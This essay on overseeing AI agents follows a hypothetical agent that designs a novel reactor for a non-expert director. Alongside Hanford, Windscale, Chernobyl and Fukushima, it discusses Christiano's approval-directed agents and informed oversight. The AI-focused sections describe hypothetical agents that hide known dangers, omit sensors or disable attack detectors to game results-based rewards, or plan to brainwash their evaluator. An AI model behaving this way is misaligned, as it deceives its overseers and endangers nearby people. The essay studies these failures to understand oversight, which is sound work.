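# AI agents that build physical systems nobody understands, and the rule that they must explain before acting

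## The agent, the overseer and the reactor plan

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. It may write and run software, order parts or send instructions to contractors. People mostly check its work by reading it or trying it out, which gets harder as the work moves beyond what they know. In the extreme case, an agent proposes to build something physical that nobody involved can assess, possibly including the agent. AI safety researchers have discussed this situation since the mid-2010s, and one obvious remedy is to make the agent explain its plan before it acts.

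The overseer judges the agent's proposed actions and can refuse them. This may be one person, a team, or a person with assistants, some of which may be AI systems. Only consequential actions need an overseer, meaning those whose bad effects would be large or hard to reverse.

An overseer's judgement can stop a particular action, and it can also shape the agent through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the agent tries something, a person or a program gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it does more of whatever scored well. The reward for a board game is easy to write down as one point for a win, none for a draw and minus one for a loss. No such formula exists for a power station, so somebody has to decide how good each attempt was, and the agent gets better at whatever they score highly.

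### A reactor for a chemical works

Suppose a firm that runs a chemical works wants its own small nuclear reactor for heat and electricity. It asks an AI agent to choose the fuel and coolant, produce the drawings, run the simulations, hire the contractors and manage construction until the reactor starts. One director has to sign off on each consequential action before the agent takes it. She trained as a civil engineer, knows the site well and can read a budget and a construction schedule, but she cannot tell whether a reactor core is sound.

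After some weeks, the agent delivers a plan. Most of it looks conventional, but the fuel rods are arranged in an irregular pattern that no existing reactor uses. In simulation, the pattern gets more heat from the same fuel, and nothing goes wrong in any run. The agent now needs a signature to order the reactor vessel.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has historically asked three basic questions of any design: what could go wrong, what equipment or ways of operating prevent it or limit the consequences, and what methods, data and models support those answers. The director would need to know the same things. The agent can write pages in answer to each question, but even after reading them all, she can't tell whether the list of failures is complete, or whether the simulation is at all reliable for a rod pattern that nobody has built.

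A real firm would also need a licence, and a regulator's staff know far more about reactors than the overseer does. But they are overseers too, and they could find a sufficiently novel design about as hard to understand as she did.

The example is invented, but parts of it are close to practice. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a post in a nuclear power newsletter, discusses a US Department of Energy announcement that the department and its partners had used an AI system named Gordian to convert a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licence-application text. This took one day, while a human team typically needs four to six weeks. The director's agent is much more advanced than Gordian, which reworked an existing analysis and did not design anything. In both cases, the writing has become fast but somebody still has to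 check it.

### Judging before and judging after

The director can judge the plan before the agent does anything, based on what she can foresee (approval in advance), or she can let the agent build and then score the outcome (judgement by results). Either method can supply the reward in training, but only approval in advance can stop a bad action.

The choice between scoring a plan by its results and scoring it by the director's approval in advance matters most when the agent can affect how the results look. Suppose the irregular rod pattern leaves one region of the core too hot, and the plan puts no temperature sensor there. A year after start-up, the director sees steady output and normal readings, so a score based on results is high. If developers train an agent on many scores like that one, it gets better at producing normal readings, and leaving out a sensor is often easier than cooling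 a core. Under approval in advance, the plan gets no credit for normal readings later. Its score depends on whether the director thinks leaving out the sensor is a good idea before she approves the plan, when she can still ask about it.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, gives a starker version, taken from the researcher Abram Demski, in which the plan is to brainwash the human evaluator. The plan scores very well if the evaluator judges the outcome, because by then the brainwashing has worked, but badly if the evaluator judges the plan before being brainwashed.

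Approval in advance can fail because the director has to notice the gap and understand what it means, as the sensor example shows. The two kinds of judgement also overlap more than their definitions suggest. People often approve a plan because similar plans worked before, which means they are relying heavily on past results. Paul Christiano, who developed much of the theory in this area, has argued that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out, but that using it brings back some of the risks of judging by results. For example, if last year's reactor only looked fine, resembling it is a poor reason to approve a new plan.

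Reactors also pose a practical problem, because a plant may run for decades and nobody can wait that long to reward the agent.

### Who understands the plan

As a working definition, an agent understands a design to the extent that it has information from which it can predict how the design will behave, including in untested conditions. By this definition, the director could fail to understand her plan in three different ways.

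(a) The agent understands the rod pattern and the director does not. The agent knows that the core overheats if two pumps fail together, but it has not told her. It may be hiding this deliberately, if training has left it with some aim other than hers and she would refuse to sign if she knew. Or, if training never rewarded it for mentioning awkward facts, it may simply produce a report that is true but incomplete. The danger to people living near the works is the same in both cases. In both cases, too, the agent has the information, so a good question or an inspection of its internal workings could uncover it.

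(b) Neither the agent nor the director understands the plan. The agent generated several million rod patterns, ran each one in a simulator and kept the one that scored highest. If the director asks why this pattern works, the agent can truthfully tell her only that it had the best score. Even a perfectly honest agent gives her no protection here, because it has no explanation to give. The harm comes from unforeseen physics, such as a vibration that the simulator leaves out, or a metal that swells after ten years of radiation in a way the software gets slightly wrong. People fairly often accept this sort of ignorance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, but a doctor can stop the tablets if they cause harm.

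(c) The agent and the director each understand part of the problem. The agent understands the core well, but its calculations assume that the electricity grid will always power the cooling pumps. The director knows that the local grid fails twice in a bad winter, but it doesn't occur to her that this is relevant to the rod pattern. The physics is ordinary and nobody has concealed anything. Either of them would have spotted the danger if they had known what the other knew. If the firm splits the job among several agents, the facts needed to spot a danger can be divided between two agents in the same way, with the director knowing neither part.

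These situations look alike to the overseer. In each she has the same drawings, clean simulation runs and request for a signature, and a single plan may well contain all of them in different places. But they need different remedies. Making agents more honest would help a great deal with a hidden pump problem, but it would do nothing for a pattern that came out of blind search. It would help with the winter grid only if somebody thought to raise the subject.

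### The particle accelerator

In a 2018 interview, Christiano, who then worked at the AI company OpenAI, described the director's position using a particle accelerator instead of a reactor. An AI proposes a design for the accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently rule out many things their AI could have done for them.

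Signing off means judging by results. That might be tolerable for an accelerator, since a failed one mostly wastes money. But the first bad result from a reactor could be a release of radioactive material, and earlier good results would have been little help in predicting it.

Refusing a plan she can't follow is probably the safe choice for an overseer deciding about one reactor. But if she refuses every such plan, her agent will be only as useful as her own understanding allows, and the firm across the river, whose director approves them, will get cheaper heat. Christiano said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason the problem exists, because people who weren't under pressure to hurry would take the time to understand. He then softened this, saying that most people want nicer things next year even without rivals, and guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would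 remain. This is why researchers keep asking whether safe methods are competitive, meaning that they yield systems about as useful and cheap as unsafe ones.

How much is lost by refusing the plan depends on whether the agent understands it. If the agent knows the reasons for its rod pattern, someone may still be able to elicit them, and the refusal only causes a delay. If the pattern came from blind search, someone has to work out the physics first. In such cases, Christiano worried that by the time agents can work out why one action succeeds, they will be proposing more sophisticated actions whose success is even harder to understand, so the overseer would never catch up.

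The natural compromise is for the overseer to refuse only until the agent has explained itself. Under this explanation rule, the agent takes no consequential action until the overseer has accepted its explanation of why the action is safe and will work.

### How the discussion developed

The idea has a fairly long history, mostly in blog posts and comment threads. Christiano started with a design he called an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than pursuing a goal like cheap power. Christiano acknowledged that this limits how well the agent can perform, since it acts only on what looks good both to it and to the overseer. He hoped to raise that limit through amplification, which strengthens the overseer by letting her consult many AI assistants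 on parts of a question. Amplification became the core of a training scheme named iterated distillation and amplification, the "IDA" of Byrnes's title.

The scheme works only if the strengthened overseer can find out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Christiano called this informed oversight. In his early, harmless example, an overseer asks for original art and the agent hands over a painting. She can't tell by looking whether it is original, because originality depends on which other pictures the agent drew on.

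One proposed way to get at that knowledge was to have the agent explain its actions. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, by William Saunders, describes a version that Christiano had raised. Developers would train the agent to output an action together with an explanation, and the reward would be the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation was. Saunders points out that a good explanation sometimes makes the action look worse. The agent then has to give up some of one part of its reward to gain more of the other, and nothing guarantees that it will give the candid explanation.

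In a 2019 forum discussion, a commenter asked Christiano why the overseer shouldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it can't see. If that was too restrictive, the commenter suggested, the agent could supply its rationale along with the action. Christiano replied that the low ratings would rule out actions that work for reasons nobody has found yet. He also didn't think that rewarding an agent for convincing its overseer with explanations would obviously teach it the right behaviour.

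It took Christiano and the commenter many comments in that exchange to discover that they were assuming different kinds of oversight. The commenter assumed an overseer who approves actions in advance, and only those she herself expects to turn out well. Christiano had in mind an agent that defends a computer network and is judged by results, earning its reward when there seems afterwards to have been no attack. Such an agent can do well by disabling whatever would have detected an attack.

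Byrnes returned to the subject in March 2026 as an outsider to Christiano's programme. He doubts that iterated distillation and amplification would ever produce very powerful systems, but he thinks there may be something in approval-directed agents and wants to keep that idea without the training scheme. He sees two obstacles, both of which Demski raised in 2018. First, a powerful AI would consider billions or trillions of plans, too many for people to inspect, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to rate them, and it might judge plans differently from the real person. Second, even a faithful imitation would know only what the person knows. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The human supervisor has no idea what the phrase means, so a copy of the supervisor inside the AI couldn't help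 rate the plan.

The director is in much the same position with her rod pattern. Byrnes is somewhat encouraged that people behave honestly out of pride, even when they could get away with a lie, because someone they admire would be appalled if they lied. He says he doesn't know whether that leads to a solution for either obstacle.

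## Why reactors are analysed before they are built

The director's best evidence for her irregular rod pattern is that nothing went wrong in any simulation run. The firm could add to it by building a small prototype and running it for a year. Nuclear engineers have relied on this kind of evidence with real reactors, and it misled them at Hanford in 1944, Windscale in 1957 and Chernobyl in 1986. Each reactor had been working until a physical effect that people had missed or disregarded came to dominate its behaviour.

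### Hanford and the spare tubes

A reactor runs at steady power when each uranium atom that splits causes, on average, exactly one more to split. Neutrons pass the reaction on, so anything else in the core that absorbs neutrons slows it down. Operators push in control rods made of material that absorbs neutrons to lower the power, and pull them out to raise it.

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, ran at half a watt, with short spells at 200 watts. Engineers learned little from it about cooling, control or shielding for a large machine, according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. DuPont, the chemical company that was to build and run the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, therefore started with an intermediate reactor, the air-cooled X-10, which had a design power of 1,000 kilowatts. The Hanford reactors were to use water cooling and run at 250,000 kilowatts.

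The physicist John Wheeler had worried that one of the substances uranium leaves behind when it splits could absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. Physicists use a unit called the barn to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. The highest value then known was about 50,000 barns, according to a recollection held by the Nuclear Museum.

Loading the first Hanford reactor took two weeks in September 1944. The reactor ran without incident from just after midnight until about 3 a.m. on 27 September, at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction but a fraction of what its designers intended. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the operators were elated. Then the power fell, and by the 28th the reactor had shut itself down. After a few days it would run again.

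Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings that night and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. Wheeler proposed that radioactive iodine was turning into xenon-135, and Enrico Fermi's calculations confirmed it. Xenon-135 turned out to have a neutron-absorption cross-section of about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the previous record.

This could not have shown up in the three good hours. Iodine-135 absorbs few neutrons, and its half-life is about 6.7 hours, according to *Xenon Poisoning*, a page in the online physics reference HyperPhysics. Three hours after start-up, the iodine has reached only about a quarter of its eventual level, and very little of it has become xenon.

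X-10 couldn't have revealed much either, because the effect depends on power. Call the neutron flux φ (the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre every second). The reactor makes xenon at a rate proportional to φ. The xenon disappears by decaying, at a rate λ, and by absorbing neutrons, at a rate σφ, where σ is its barn value converted to square centimetres. Once the xenon has settled at a steady level, the neutrons it takes, as a share of the most it could ever take, are

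σφ / (λ + σφ).

HyperPhysics gives xenon-135 a half-life of 9.2 hours and an absorption cross-section of about 3 million barns. With these figures, the share of xenon atoms that absorb a neutron before decaying reaches one half at a flux of roughly 7 trillion neutrons per square centimetre per second. At a hundredth of that flux the share is about 1%, small enough to overlook. A team that measured the loss of neutrons to xenon at low power and assumed it would stay that small would have badly underestimated the loss at higher power.

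DuPont's engineers rescued the reactor with a precaution they had taken for other reasons. They had given it 2,004 fuel tubes, many more than the physicists thought it needed. Some scientists had objected to this as excessive caution, according to Atomic Archive. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Roger Rohrbacher repeats the story that Fermi considered 1,500 tubes sufficient. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit for the rest. The museum names George Graves, while a participant's letter, Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, credits Hood Worthington, who had applied the chemical industry's usual margin of one third. (1,500 and a third is 2,000, so the stories at least agree on the size.)

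With fuel in the extra tubes, the reactor could sustain the reaction despite the xenon. According to the letter, the output levelled off with around 1,950 tubes in use, which left the engineers very few to spare. They could not have enlarged the core if they had needed more, because it was sealed behind ten feet of shielding.

A generous margin can therefore protect people from a danger they haven't thought of, so the director has good reason to ask how much margin her plan contains. But nobody had sized Hanford's margin with xenon in mind, so it was partly luck that the margin was large enough. It was also lucky that the surprise slowed the reaction down, because if it had sped the reaction up by as much, nobody would have had a night to plot the readings.

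### Windscale and the routine release

The two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, consisted of uranium fuel in large blocks of graphite, cooled by air blown through them. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, somewhat like a compressed spring. This stored energy is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner. If the graphite gets warm enough, atoms fall back into place and release the energy as heat.

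Damn Interesting's *The Windscale Disaster*, a popular account, reports that when people built the plant, they did not understand how its graphite would store energy. After two years of operation, the staff saw unexpected rises in temperature, once while the reactor was shut down. They began heating the graphite from time to time to release the stored energy under supervision, and by 1957 this "Wigner release" was routine.

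In October 1957 the operators carried out another energy release on Pile No. 1, which had been heating unusually. The release eased the core temperatures, but they noticed a continuing problem in fuel channel 2053, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025). A fire in the core then spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside on 10 and 11 October. Sir William Penney's committee of inquiry interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits within nine days, but the government did not publish its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* until 1988.

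The operators had learned less from the earlier releases than the number of releases might suggest. Between releases, the graphite absorbed more neutrons, unevenly, so each release began with a different amount of stored energy in different places. The operators had a procedure that had worked, but no reliable way to calculate how much energy remained and where. Engineers had also placed the thermometers where the fuel ran hottest in normal operation, but during a release the hottest places were elsewhere. The director's plan also has no sensor in the overheated region.

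Filters at the top of the chimneys limited the harm. Sir John Cockcroft, a pioneer of nuclear physics, had argued that if fire broke out at the rear of the reactor, the uranium could ignite and radioactive material would escape up the chimney. The builders ignored him until late in construction and then had to fit the filters to finished chimneys, while engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies". He had followed one failure from the core to the open air and asked what would stop it on the way, which he could do without knowing how a fire would start or how likely one was.

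### Chernobyl and the rods that started the reaction

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which cooling water flows through tubes in a stack of graphite. The graphite helps sustain the chain reaction, while the water absorbs some of the neutrons. When water boils into steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, which can leave more to split uranium, raising the power and boiling more water. Engineers call the strength of this effect the void coefficient, where a void is a steam bubble. If the coefficient is positive, boiling speeds up the reaction.

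*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) report on the accident and the fullest official account of it. It includes a Soviet state commission's report comparing the reactor's design with the safety rules of its time.

The calculated void coefficient was negative for both a new core and steady running. From 1973 onwards, engineers measured it in multiples of β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay after an atom splits. These delayed neutrons make a reactor slow enough to control. If a disturbance adds more than 1β, the reaction can grow without them, far faster than anyone can respond. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the engineers measured −0.22β with fresh fuel and 211 extra absorbers in the core. As the fuel burned and the staff removed absorbers, the coefficient rose to +5.1β. It changed in nearly the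 same way at two Chernobyl reactors.

So a start-up test on a new core gave a reassuring result, and the dangerous behaviour appeared as the fuel aged. All these measurements came from reactors running above half power. The commission found no calculations or data for lower power levels, and the designers had set no limit on operating at them.

The control rods also had a defect. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when operators pulled a rod all the way up, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel beneath the graphite. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and as they came down, the graphite pushed that water out. Since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up.

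The effect of this depended on where the rods started. Later research found that with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, a scram cut the reaction strongly, but with the equivalent of seven, it increased the reaction for the first eight seconds.

Physicists discovered the effect late in 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes to the rods, but made none. He also proposed restrictions on pulling rods out completely, but nobody imposed them. According to the IAEA group, people widely believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

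These conditions arose on 26 April 1986, during an experiment to check the plant's emergency electricity supply. The crew meant to run the test with the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power collapsed to 30 and they could recover only 200, about 6% of full power. Xenon was part of the reason. As HyperPhysics explains, iodine from the earlier, higher power kept turning into xenon after the crew lowered the power, while fewer neutrons remained to burn the xenon away. To keep the reaction going, the crew withdrew nearly all the rods. That made the void coefficient more positive and put the rods where a scram would do the most harm.

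The operators had learned to keep a minimum number of rods in the core to spread the power evenly, but nobody had told them that the number also affected the void coefficient. The computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each reading. Nobody in the control room had both the designers' knowledge of how the rods behaved and the operators' knowledge of where they were.

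The crew triggered a scram, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA group concluded that the scram may well have been decisive, but that nobody knows for certain what began the surge. It thought the slowing water pumps had contributed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, disputed this in a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, writing that the flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator coped with it. The disagreement matters less because, as the group said, a defect that could have destroyed the reactor needed fixing even if it did not cause this accident.

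Experts were slow to find the right explanation for the Chernobyl accident. At a meeting in Vienna in 1986, Soviet specialists blamed an unlikely combination of rule violations by the crew. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and did not look for alternatives. Six years later, they put most of the emphasis on the design of the control rods and safety systems. They had learned that some of the supposed violations, such as running below 700 megawatts, were not against the rules at the time.

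### How much a clean record can prove

RBMK reactors had been running since 1973, and a defender of the design could have cited those years as evidence that it was safe. How much such a record proves can partly be calculated.

Let p be the chance that a reactor suffers core damage (severe overheating or destruction of its fuel) in one year, and suppose that p stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of n years without core damage is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

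(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher failure rate, the chance of that run would have been less than 5%.

A common target for new reactors is no more than one core-damage event in 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. After n reactor-years without core damage, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, so showing from experience alone that a design meets the target would take about 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. All the world's power reactors had accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years by the mid-2020s. The 440 or so in service add about 440 a year, so reaching 300,000 would take more than six centuries.

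Even 20,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would rule out only rates above about one in 6,700 per year. In fact, one core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The industry's record doesn't simply carry over to a new design, which is a different machine and may be safer or less safe. If the chemical works ran its own reactor for ten years without a failure, the exact formula would still allow a failure rate of about one in four per year.

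Even if the director's agent has simulated 300,000 reactor-years, the arithmetic applies only to the simulator. If the software leaves out a vibration that cracks the rods, a million more runs provide no new evidence about that vibration. Real reactor-years have a similar problem when they aren't independent. The Fukushima cores melted because of a single tsunami, so the three neighbouring reactors did not provide three separate trials of whether the site could survive a tsunami.

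The value of p also changes. Xenon's effects took hours to appear, the void coefficient changed over months of fuel use, and the first sign of trouble in Windscale's graphite came after two years. RBMKs had run for thousands of days above half power, but this provided almost no evidence of how Chernobyl's aged core would behave at 6% power, full of xenon and with its rods withdrawn. Ordinary operation avoided that combination, so it was rare in the record, but it became likely once the crew tried to continue the experiment.

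People usually learn from experience by failing and trying again, which works only if the failures are tolerable. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a physicist who spent six years at an engineering research firm gives the extreme example of someone who fears that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one two tenths as powerful, and so on upwards wouldn't help, because the tests could all be harmless until one set the atmosphere on fire.

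### Calculating safety from the parts

Engineers support numbers like one in 100,000 mostly by building them up from events that are common enough to measure. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once in ten years. Its backup generators fail to start once in 100 attempts, and a separate battery-powered cooling system also fails once in 100. If those failures are independent, all three coincide at a rate of

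0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years. Staff can start a generator hundreds of times and count the failures, so nobody has to wait 300,000 years.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. If one generator failure in five has a cause that also disables the batteries, the rate becomes about one in 5,000 years, which is about twenty times higher, even though the test results for each machine look the same. Only someone who understands the plant, and knows for instance that both systems are in the same basement, can tell which calculation to use.

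The physicist describes this understanding in projects that must work the first time, such as missile guidance or a sensor for the Sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers know what the device must do and under what conditions. They have a model that calculates the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of each part, and it predicts that the device will work. They then heat, shake and irradiate the device, and compare the measurements with the model's predictions. They learn little from a pass alone. If the device passes but vibrates at a frequency the model didn't predict, they have found something they don't understand while it is still cheap to investigate.

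The early RBMK measurements were a warning. The designers had predicted a negative void coefficient, but the engineers measured a strongly positive one. In 1976 they introduced richer fuel and an automatic control system, but nobody properly explained the discrepancy, and operators ran the plants with whatever values they found in practice.

The physicist distinguishes between reliability and robustness using the example of a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but hardly ever in cold rain. More indoor laps won't help anyone predict how the car will perform in cold rain, because that requires understanding how tyres interact with water.

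His subject is artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any work a person can, and he doubts that anyone can yet apply these methods to it. Engineers can specify exactly what a sensor should do, but nobody can specify in advance what an AI that founds and runs an innovative company should do on a given day. One commenter replied that it might be enough to specify the outcomes to prevent. Another, who had worked on large cloud systems, warned that beyond roughly 99.9% reliability, each improvement costs far more money than the last and sacrifices far more speed and features. The director is better placed than someone who must certify the agent itself, because people can specify what a reactor has to do. She can insist on these methods for the rod pattern even if nobody knows how to apply them to the agent that produced it.

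### What a licence adds

Licensing makes much of this analysis a legal duty and requires people other than the designer to review it. Under the traditional US procedure, a company submits a preliminary safety analysis to get permission to build, and a final one to get permission to operate. The regulator's engineers question both, and a standing committee of outside experts also reviews them. US quality rules also require that the people who check a design are not the ones who produced it.

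The work then stops at hold points until the responsible people have looked at the results and agreed to continue. After loading the fuel, the operators start the chain reaction at very low power. They measure how strongly each group of rods slows it and how it responds to temperature, and compare the results with the analysis. Then they raise the power in steps. Low-power tests are useful because mistakes during them usually do little damage, but Hanford's xenon hardly appeared at low power, and an RBMK was most dangerous at low power. Whoever chooses the steps therefore needs to know which effects could first appear between one step and the next.

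The Soviet Union formally had much of this system. Its rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards, so that the regulator could approve or reject each one. The safety report for Chernobyl's second pair of reactors had no such list, though the commission later found many departures. Three government bodies still approved the report in 1975. One of them, the committee responsible for nuclear safety, belonged until 1984 to the ministry in charge of the reactor's development. The IAEA group judged that a truly independent review would surely have exposed the defects.

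An independent review might not have exposed all of the reactor's flaws. The commission noted that a proper analysis of the core needed three-dimensional computer models, which became available only shortly before the accident. A reviewer with the same poor software could have reached the same wrong answer about how the reactor would behave without its cooling water. But measurements had already revealed the positive void coefficient and the faulty rods, so a reviewer could have asked about those without an advanced model.

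### Fukushima and a wrong number at the start

Japan analysed and licensed the Fukushima Daiichi plant before construction, but the analysis underestimated the tsunami risk. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, originally planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down as designed, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site, including the generators, the switchgear and, in some units, the batteries. Three cores lost cooling and melted because one flood could reach all the backup systems, which the diagrams had shown as separate.

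In 2008 the company's engineers calculated, from a government assessment of earthquake risk, that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers treated the result as provisional and asked an engineering society to study the method. As with the RBMK rods, the people who could have acted on the information delayed.

So an analysis can be careful at every step and still start from a wrong number. The director needn't be a nuclear engineer to ask what her agent assumed about floods and power cuts, where each figure came from, and what would happen if the flood or power cut were twice as bad. She would probably do this better than a reactor physicist who had never visited the site. But such questions wouldn't help her with the rod pattern, because she doesn't know which assumptions matter there.

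### When an AI system writes the safety report

Companies and government laboratories have started to use AI to prepare these documents. The US Department of Energy, for example, has used Gordian. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory announced it was working with Microsoft on software to compile the engineering and safety reports for licence applications.

To speed up licensing, a presidential order in May 2025 told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. US rules still require an applicant to give the commission complete and accurate information, and the company remains responsible for that information whether a person or an AI drafted the text.

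The argument for using AI to draft applications is sensible. Much of an application describes standard equipment in a prescribed format, and an engineer who spends six weeks rearranging old text has six fewer weeks to work on the rods. If the underlying analysis is sound and people check the draft, little is lost by producing it faster.

Engineers often find problems by writing the report. Someone who has to explain in her own words why the pumps can't all fail together may notice halfway through that they can. A program trained on successful applications can write a fluent explanation whether or not anyone has done the analysis, so the problem may go unnoticed. The Chernobyl safety report would have been a poor example for such a program, because it won approval without its most important list.

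The risk grows if one system does more of the job. Suppose the director's agent designs the core, runs the simulations and writes the safety report, and wrongly assumes the grid will always power the cooling pumps. The design, simulations and report will all share that assumption. A reviewer who compares them will find that they agree, but she won't learn what happens to the pumps in a winter power cut.

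## Why an overseer without the expertise cannot judge the plan

A director who can't rely on the agent's own report has to score the plan herself. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, formally states what her score must achieve. It also explains why an overseer can fail at this even if she is more intelligent than the agent.

### Errors the agent can predict

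Let y be an action the agent could take, such as submitting a particular reactor design. The overseer gives the action a score, B(y), which is the agent's reward. The action also has a true value, U(y), which is how good it really is by the overseer's own standards. She wants an agent that maximises B to also maximise U.

This works if B is an efficient estimate of U relative to the agent. The overseer's score may be wrong, but the agent must be unable to predict the direction of the error. For every action y,

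E[U(y) | what the agent knows] = E[B(y) | what the agent knows],

where E stands for the expected (average) value. If this holds, the action with the highest expected score also has the highest expected true value, so the agent gains nothing by aiming at the score.

Suppose the agent is choosing between a conventional design and a cheaper one that leaves out a backup pump. It expects the conventional design to be worth 6 points and to score 6. It expects the cheaper design to be worth 2 points but to score 8, because the director won't notice that the pump is missing. An agent trained to maximise its score will submit the cheaper design. If the director instead misjudged both designs by three points at random, this would do less harm, because the agent couldn't plan around those errors.

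Arbital assumes an overseer who is smarter than the agent, but even she may be unable to judge the agent's output, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing it that she never has. In one of its examples, the overseer wants a partly filled Sudoku grid that can be completed. The agent solves the puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can find solutions too, but most of them don't match the agent's entries, so she can't tell whether its grid can be completed. The agent knows it can, because it took the entries from a finished grid.

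The director is in a worse position, since her agent may also know far more physics than she does. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that people overseeing a less capable system can read a record of what it did, decide whether it did anything wrong, and use the verdict to correct it. A more capable system may do things too complex for them to follow, with faults too subtle to notice, so they have no reliable ground truth. The director therefore can't measure how wrong her own scores are, which makes them hard to improve.

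### Seeing what the agent sees

In Christiano's painting example, the overseer can have far more work to do than the agent. The agent can plagiarise by copying one existing picture with a few changes, but to be sure that a painting is original, the overseer has to consider every picture it might resemble. A log of what the agent looked at while painting would expose the copying, unless the agent memorised the source during training. In that case no such log exists, and the information is somewhere in the millions or billions of numbers that determine the agent's behaviour. Similarly, if the agent had adapted its rod pattern from an abandoned test reactor whose fuel cracked, the director would have to know about that reactor to recognise the danger.

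More complete logs may not help an overseer who can't interpret them. Christiano's network-defending agent could earn its reward by disabling the alarms. Suppose the network's owner tries to prevent this by recording every bit the agent sends or receives. A harmless-looking sequence of bits can still cause a lot of trouble, and he can't tell which sequences will. An attack could hide in any traffic he doesn't understand, as easily as if he had never recorded it.

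The agent can tell the sequences apart because reasoning about networks earned it more reward in training. The owner could study the same training data, but Christiano pointed out that the owner might not learn everything the agent learned from it.

The director can likewise open every drawing and simulation file and still not know that a certain spacing between rods lets one of them vibrate. Approving only the parts she understands doesn't solve this, because she may understand what a part does without knowing its other effects. She knows that a steel bracket holds up a pipe, for example, but not that the bracket's cobalt will become radioactive. As Christiano remarked, any real action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't, and they can't rule out the existence of others.

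### How choosing the best design selects the flaw

One commenter suggested to Christiano that the overseer could ask how much she would approve of an action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve a bad idea, but she makes such mistakes with her own ideas too. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves usually understand why those decisions work, unless they are lucky or run a very powerful search. He added that powerful searches are scary for the same reason the agent is.

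A search can mislead an overseer even if nothing in it is designed to deceive her. Suppose the agent generates 1,000 reactor designs and submits the one that the director will score highest. Of these, 990 are sound, and their scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other ten have a flaw that she can't see. It makes them cheaper, which raises their scores by two standard deviations, so their scores follow the same distribution but with an average of 2.

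If the director picked a design at random, she would get a flawed one 1% of the time, but flawed designs are much more common among very high scores. About 0.135% of a standard normal distribution lies above 3, so on average 990 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.3 sound designs score more than 3. For flawed designs, a score of 3 is only one standard deviation above the group's average. About 15.9% of them score higher than that, which gives 10 × 0.159 ≈ 1.6 designs. Above a score of 4, flawed designs outnumber sound ones by about seven to one.

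To get the exact chance that the winner is flawed, let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) the chance of a value below x. One of the ten flawed designs has to score x, while the other nine and all 990 sound designs score less. Adding this up over every possible x gives

P = ∫ 10 φ(x − 2) Φ(x − 2)⁹ Φ(x)⁹⁹⁰ dx ≈ 0.66.

So the top-scoring design is flawed about two times in three.

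A longer search makes this worse, even if the proportion of flawed candidates stays at 1%:

| Candidates | Flawed candidates | Chance that the winner is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 97% |

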